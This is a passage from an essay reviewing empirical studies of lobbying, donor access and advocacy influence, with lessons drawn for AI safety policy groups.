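Slightly under half of the offices in each group agreed to a meeting, so mentioning donations hardly affected whether visitors got one, but it greatly affected whom they met. Donors met someone in the top three rows in 19 per cent of offices, against 5.5 per cent for constituents. If the wording had no effect, a gap that large would arise by chance less than one time in a hundred. The gap for members of Congress alone is less certain because it is based on only eight meetings.

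Nobody knows why the word "donors" worked. Staff may have hoped for money, or assumed that donors knew or cared more about the bill. All the visitors were also constituents, so the experiment doesn't show how a donor from elsewhere would have fared.

The CREDO study shows even less about influence. Only nine representatives cosponsored the bill during the study, at the same rate in both groups, and several representatives whose offices never answered CREDO's emails eventually cosponsored it. Congress never voted on the bill. A better meeting may have had a large effect or none, and the study can't show which.

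The result may not hold at other levels of government. In *Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*, Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez tested whether municipalities in five American states complied more readily with freedom-of-information requests from donors, and found no evidence that they did. But handing over a document takes less of a senior official's time than a meeting does, so both results can be right.

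The CREDO experiment is mildly encouraging for an AI safety charity that cannot give to candidates. Many offices will send someone to meet a group that does not mention donations, though probably a junior aide.

### What clients pay lobbyists for

Many American lobbyists used to work for the politicians they now lobby. They say that clients pay for their knowledge of policy and procedure, while critics say that clients pay for their connections. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) separates the two explanations by examining what happens to a senator's former aides when the senator leaves office. The aides keep their knowledge but lose a connection to a sitting senator.

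Blanes i Vidal and colleagues used the reports that lobbying firms had to file every six months from 1998 to 2008, which list each client, the fee and the lobbyists involved. They compared former aides whose old boss left Congress with those whose old boss stayed. After a senator left, fees on contracts involving that senator's former aides fell by 24 per cent. In a 2011 version of the paper, they estimated this loss at about $182,000 a year for a typical former aide. Revenue was not already falling before the senator left, and it was still about 20 per cent lower three years later. The loss was 36 per cent for aides to senators on the Finance Committee, which writes tax law. Aides to senators who sat on neither the Finance nor the Appropriations Committee had no clear loss.

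These figures cover whole contracts, often shared among several lobbyists, so they are not the lobbyists' own incomes. The study leaves out lobbyists who work directly for a company or charity, and it has no direct evidence that clients got anything for their money.

Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi (2014), in *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?*, used records covering about 37,000 lobbyists. They counted lobbyists as connected to a politician if they had given to the politician's campaign, and as experts if they worked on a narrow range of issues. When a politician moved from a health committee to a defence committee, connected lobbyists tended to start working on defence. Clients paid 8 to 10 per cent more when the lobbying team had a relevant connection, but only 3 to 5 per cent more when it had a relevant expert.

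Expertise still seemed to help lobbyists reach politicians from the other party, which matters for AI safety groups. Politicians mostly dealt with lobbyists from their own party, but opposing partisans made up about 26 per cent of a politician's connected specialists, compared with about 17 per cent of the connected generalists. This fits the idea that politicians cross party lines when they want information. Such specialists were rare, though, making up under 8 per cent of the average politician's connected lobbyists.

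Bertrand and colleagues also found that when Congress became busier with a subject, specialists in it did not earn more. Instead, generalists started lobbying on it. Congress has been busier with AI since 2023, so safety groups can expect to compete for officials' time with many lobbyists who know the officials better than they know the technology.

Both studies measure what clients will pay, and clients can misjudge a lobbyist's influence. A company that cannot observe that influence may pay for connections because they are easy to see.

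### Does lobbying change a legislator's position?

Scholars Strategy Network's *How Do Lobbyists Influence Bills in State Legislatures?* points out that it is hard to tell which piece of information affected a vote, because legislators hear from staff, voters, journalists and each other. The political scientist Adam Zelizer has tested the effect of information on votes using real bills.

In 2015 Zelizer arranged for members of an American state legislature to receive research on randomly chosen bills about veterans. *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (Zelizer 2018) reports that the research raised cosponsorship by 60 per cent. The starting rate was low, so the increase was about one new cosponsor for every 20 legislators briefed, as he explained in the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*. Research that criticised one of the bills reduced support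 for it, which suggests that legislators were responding to the content and not just to the attention.

A staffer for the legislature's Veterans' Caucus had given those briefings. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) tested whether lobbyists could do the same, in four experiments with three lobbyists in two states. The first, in the same legislature as the 2015 study, compared the staffer with a disabled veteran who campaigned on the issue, and both gave the same information in person. In the other three, lobbyists for colleges sent legislators research and asked them to tweet in support of education funding. The table shows how often legislators publicly backed the measure.

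| Experiment | Who provided the research | Sign of support | Not given research | Given research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Southern state, 2016 | Campaigning veteran | Cosponsoring | 16.3% | 13.5% |
| Southern state, 2016 | Caucus staffer | Cosponsoring | 16.3% | 26.7% |
| Northern state, 2016 | College's lobbyist | Tweeting | 2.9% | 1.4% |
| Northern state, 2017 | College's lobbyist | Tweeting | 3.4% | 2.4% |
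| Northern state, 2018 | Trade association president | Tweeting | 0% | 0% |

None of the lobbyists increased support, and the small declines could easily be chance. The staffer did increase it, though by less than the table suggests, because he happened to get more popular bills. After allowing for that, Camp and colleagues estimate the effect at about four percentage points.

They conclude that legislators are wary of information from lobbyists. The first experiment supports this, but it compared one staffer with one campaigner, so their personalities may explain some of the difference. The three email experiments are weaker evidence against lobbying, because hardly anyone tweeted and emailing a fact sheet takes much less effort than a year of meetings.

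Still, all three lobbyists already had strong relationships in their legislatures, and these did not make their research persuasive. This counts somewhat against the view that advocates should stay on friendly terms with officials because it makes them easier to persuade. The staffer's success is more encouraging for programmes like Horizon's, which place experts inside offices.

Two other experiments that Camp and colleagues describe suggest that it matters who does the lobbying and where. In one, a phone call from an interest group's employee did not make state legislators more likely to support the group's bill, but there was some evidence that calls from constituents did. In the other, lobbyists won more public support from legislators when they took legislative staff to dinner, but not when they met staff in the capitol building.

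Advocates often bring polls to lobbying meetings. But *Understanding and Reducing Bias among Political and Social Elites* (Kalla 2018) reports an experiment in which most state legislators did not care about learning what the public thought.

Winning over one legislator can help win over others. *When one state legislator changes their position expect others to follow* (Zelizer, 2019) describes two field experiments in which legislators took cues from colleagues. This fits ControlAI's experience of signatories recruiting their colleagues.

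### From a legislator's support to a new policy

Changing one legislator's position is usually not enough to pass a law. *Talking Shops* (Zelizer, 2022) reports two experiments in a bipartisan caucus, where discussing a bill doubled support for it but rarely changed what happened to it. Butler and Miller (2022) note in *Does Lobbying Affect Bill Advancement?* that few studies have linked lobbying to the fate of bills, partly because few legislatures record which groups lobbied on which side.

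The largest study of lobbying outcomes is *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), by Frank Baumgartner and four other political scientists. They avoided famous cases by picking Washington lobbyists at random and asking each about their most recent issue. They followed the resulting 98 issues, many of them obscure, from 1999 to 2002. Policy had not changed on about 60 per cent of the issues after four years. The side with more money did not reliably win, but they did not conclude that money is useless, because existing policy already reflects the advantages that wealthy groups had in the past, and both sides of a dispute often include some wealthy allies.

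Existing policy usually survives, whoever defends it. This finding suggests that the 2025 vote against a moratorium on state AI laws may have owed less to the coalition's lobbying than to the advantage of defending existing policy. When the same groups ask Congress for compulsory audits, they have to overcome that advantage. A tactic that worked well for blocking the moratorium may therefore do little to pass a safety law.

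*Lobbying and Democracy* (2025) estimates the effect of lobbying on votes in Congress about the environment, health care, immigration and trade. It finds that lobbying had a modest effect and mostly moved legislators towards what their own districts wanted. Conservative groups, for instance, tended to lobby members from conservative districts. But most lobbying contacts aren't recorded, so the study uses campaign contributions as a proxy, and its estimates depend on a mathematical model of how legislators vote.

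### Do radicals help moderates?

Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested the radical flank effect in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022). In two online experiments, 2,772 people read about a moderate animal rights or climate group. Some also read about a more radical group in the same movement. The researchers varied the radical group's demands and tactics separately.

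Support for the moderates rose when the radicals used extreme tactics, such as property destruction or violence, but not when they made extreme demands. The extreme tactics made the moderates seem less radical by comparison, and participants identified with the moderates more.

This result counts somewhat against the idea that ControlAI helped make Andy Burnham's proposals look moderate, because ControlAI demands a ban on superintelligence but its tactics are briefings and letters. However, the participants were ordinary people reading short descriptions, and a prime minister weighing a bill against a weaker alternative may react differently. The result also doesn't support using violence, even on tactical grounds, because the study measured support for the moderate group, not whether officials would still meet it or how much harm the radicals did.

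### When donors and their grantees agree

In *Hall of Mirrors* (2021), Bertrand, Bombardini, Trebbi and two other economists matched grants from American companies' charitable foundations with public comments on proposed federal rules from 2003 to 2016. They were looking for better evidence of donors' influence than agreement between donors and grant recipients.

Soon after receiving a grant from a company, a nonprofit became more likely to comment on the same rules as that company. Its comments also resembled the company's more closely than other nonprofits' comments did. When a company's recent grantees had commented on a rule, the agency's discussion of the final rule was closer to the company's own comment. An official who didn't know about the grant might reasonably think that the company and the nonprofit had reached the same view independently.

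The timing makes it harder to say that the company and the charity had always agreed, but it does not rule out innocent explanations. For example, a company may give to a charity because it knows the charity is about to take up an issue. Similar wording is also weaker evidence than a changed rule.

The study is a good reason to watch Public First, which Anthropic helps to fund. It doesn't show that Public First has changed its views, and its findings are about charities that comment on regulations, not political networks like Public First. The study's method would work well in AI policy if advocacy groups published their donors, because researchers could then check whether a group's submissions moved closer to a company's after the company gave it a grant.

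### How companies and others try to influence AI policy

There is less research on AI lobbying. Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts in 2024. Agenda-setting came up in 15 of the interviews as a way for companies to influence policy, direct advocacy in 13 and control over information in nine. The interviews show what informed people suspected before AI companies' money reached the 2026 elections, but not how often any of these methods worked.

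Tran and colleagues measured the supply of information in public comments on federal AI policy. They started with 13,698 comments and excluded very short ones and mass mailings. They then used a language model to extract every citation and checked the results against a sample they had labelled by hand.

Comments from governments, universities, civil society groups and trade associations cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as business comments of the same length. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the business rate. Companies may not need to cite much themselves, because trade associations, which often represent them, cited more than three times as many legal sources as companies did. Organisations in every sector commonly cited their own work, but 38 organisations made 55 per cent of these self-citations. Thirteen of the 38 were civil society groups, so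 advocates who criticise companies for giving regulators their own research may be open to the same criticism.

The study doesn't show whether regulators believed any of this evidence, and many of the consultations have not led to a rule. Earlier work that Tran and colleagues review is divided on how much comments matter. Some researchers found that agencies respond to comments, especially those from businesses. Alexander Love examined 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 and found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments to reject them, which helps a rule survive in court. This is a further problem with counting citations, as CeSIA does, because a citation can show that an official read something without showing that it changed anything.

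### What the studies did not test

None of these studies tested whether a group loses access when it criticises an official. CREDO's emails and the lobbyists' briefings were all polite. The evidence that connections are valuable makes it plausible that losing a friend in office harms a group, but that evidence comes from senators retiring, not from quarrels with them. Nader and Claybrook remained on good enough terms after their quarrel for her to run Public Citizen, but nobody knows how typical that is.

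The studies also did not test whether access to officials makes advocates less critical. *Hall of Mirrors* comes closest, but it concerns donors, not officials. Researchers could test for co-optation by comparing groups that got seats on an advisory committee with similar groups that narrowly missed out, and checking whose published criticism faded without a matching change in policy.

The null results are also consistent with Hall and Deardorff's theory that lobbying works as a subsidy to allies. Camp and colleagues measured whether legislators took a public position. Under the subsidy theory, lobbying would instead affect how hard existing supporters worked on a bill, which a count of cosponsors or tweets would miss.

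Advocates could run some of the missing experiments themselves. A coalition planning to publish critical scorecards on 100 legislators could first publish a random half, wait three months, and compare how many offices in each group accepted a meeting or changed position. Legislators talk to each other, so if one member's bad score made a colleague in the unscored group more cautious, the experiment would understate the effect of the criticism.
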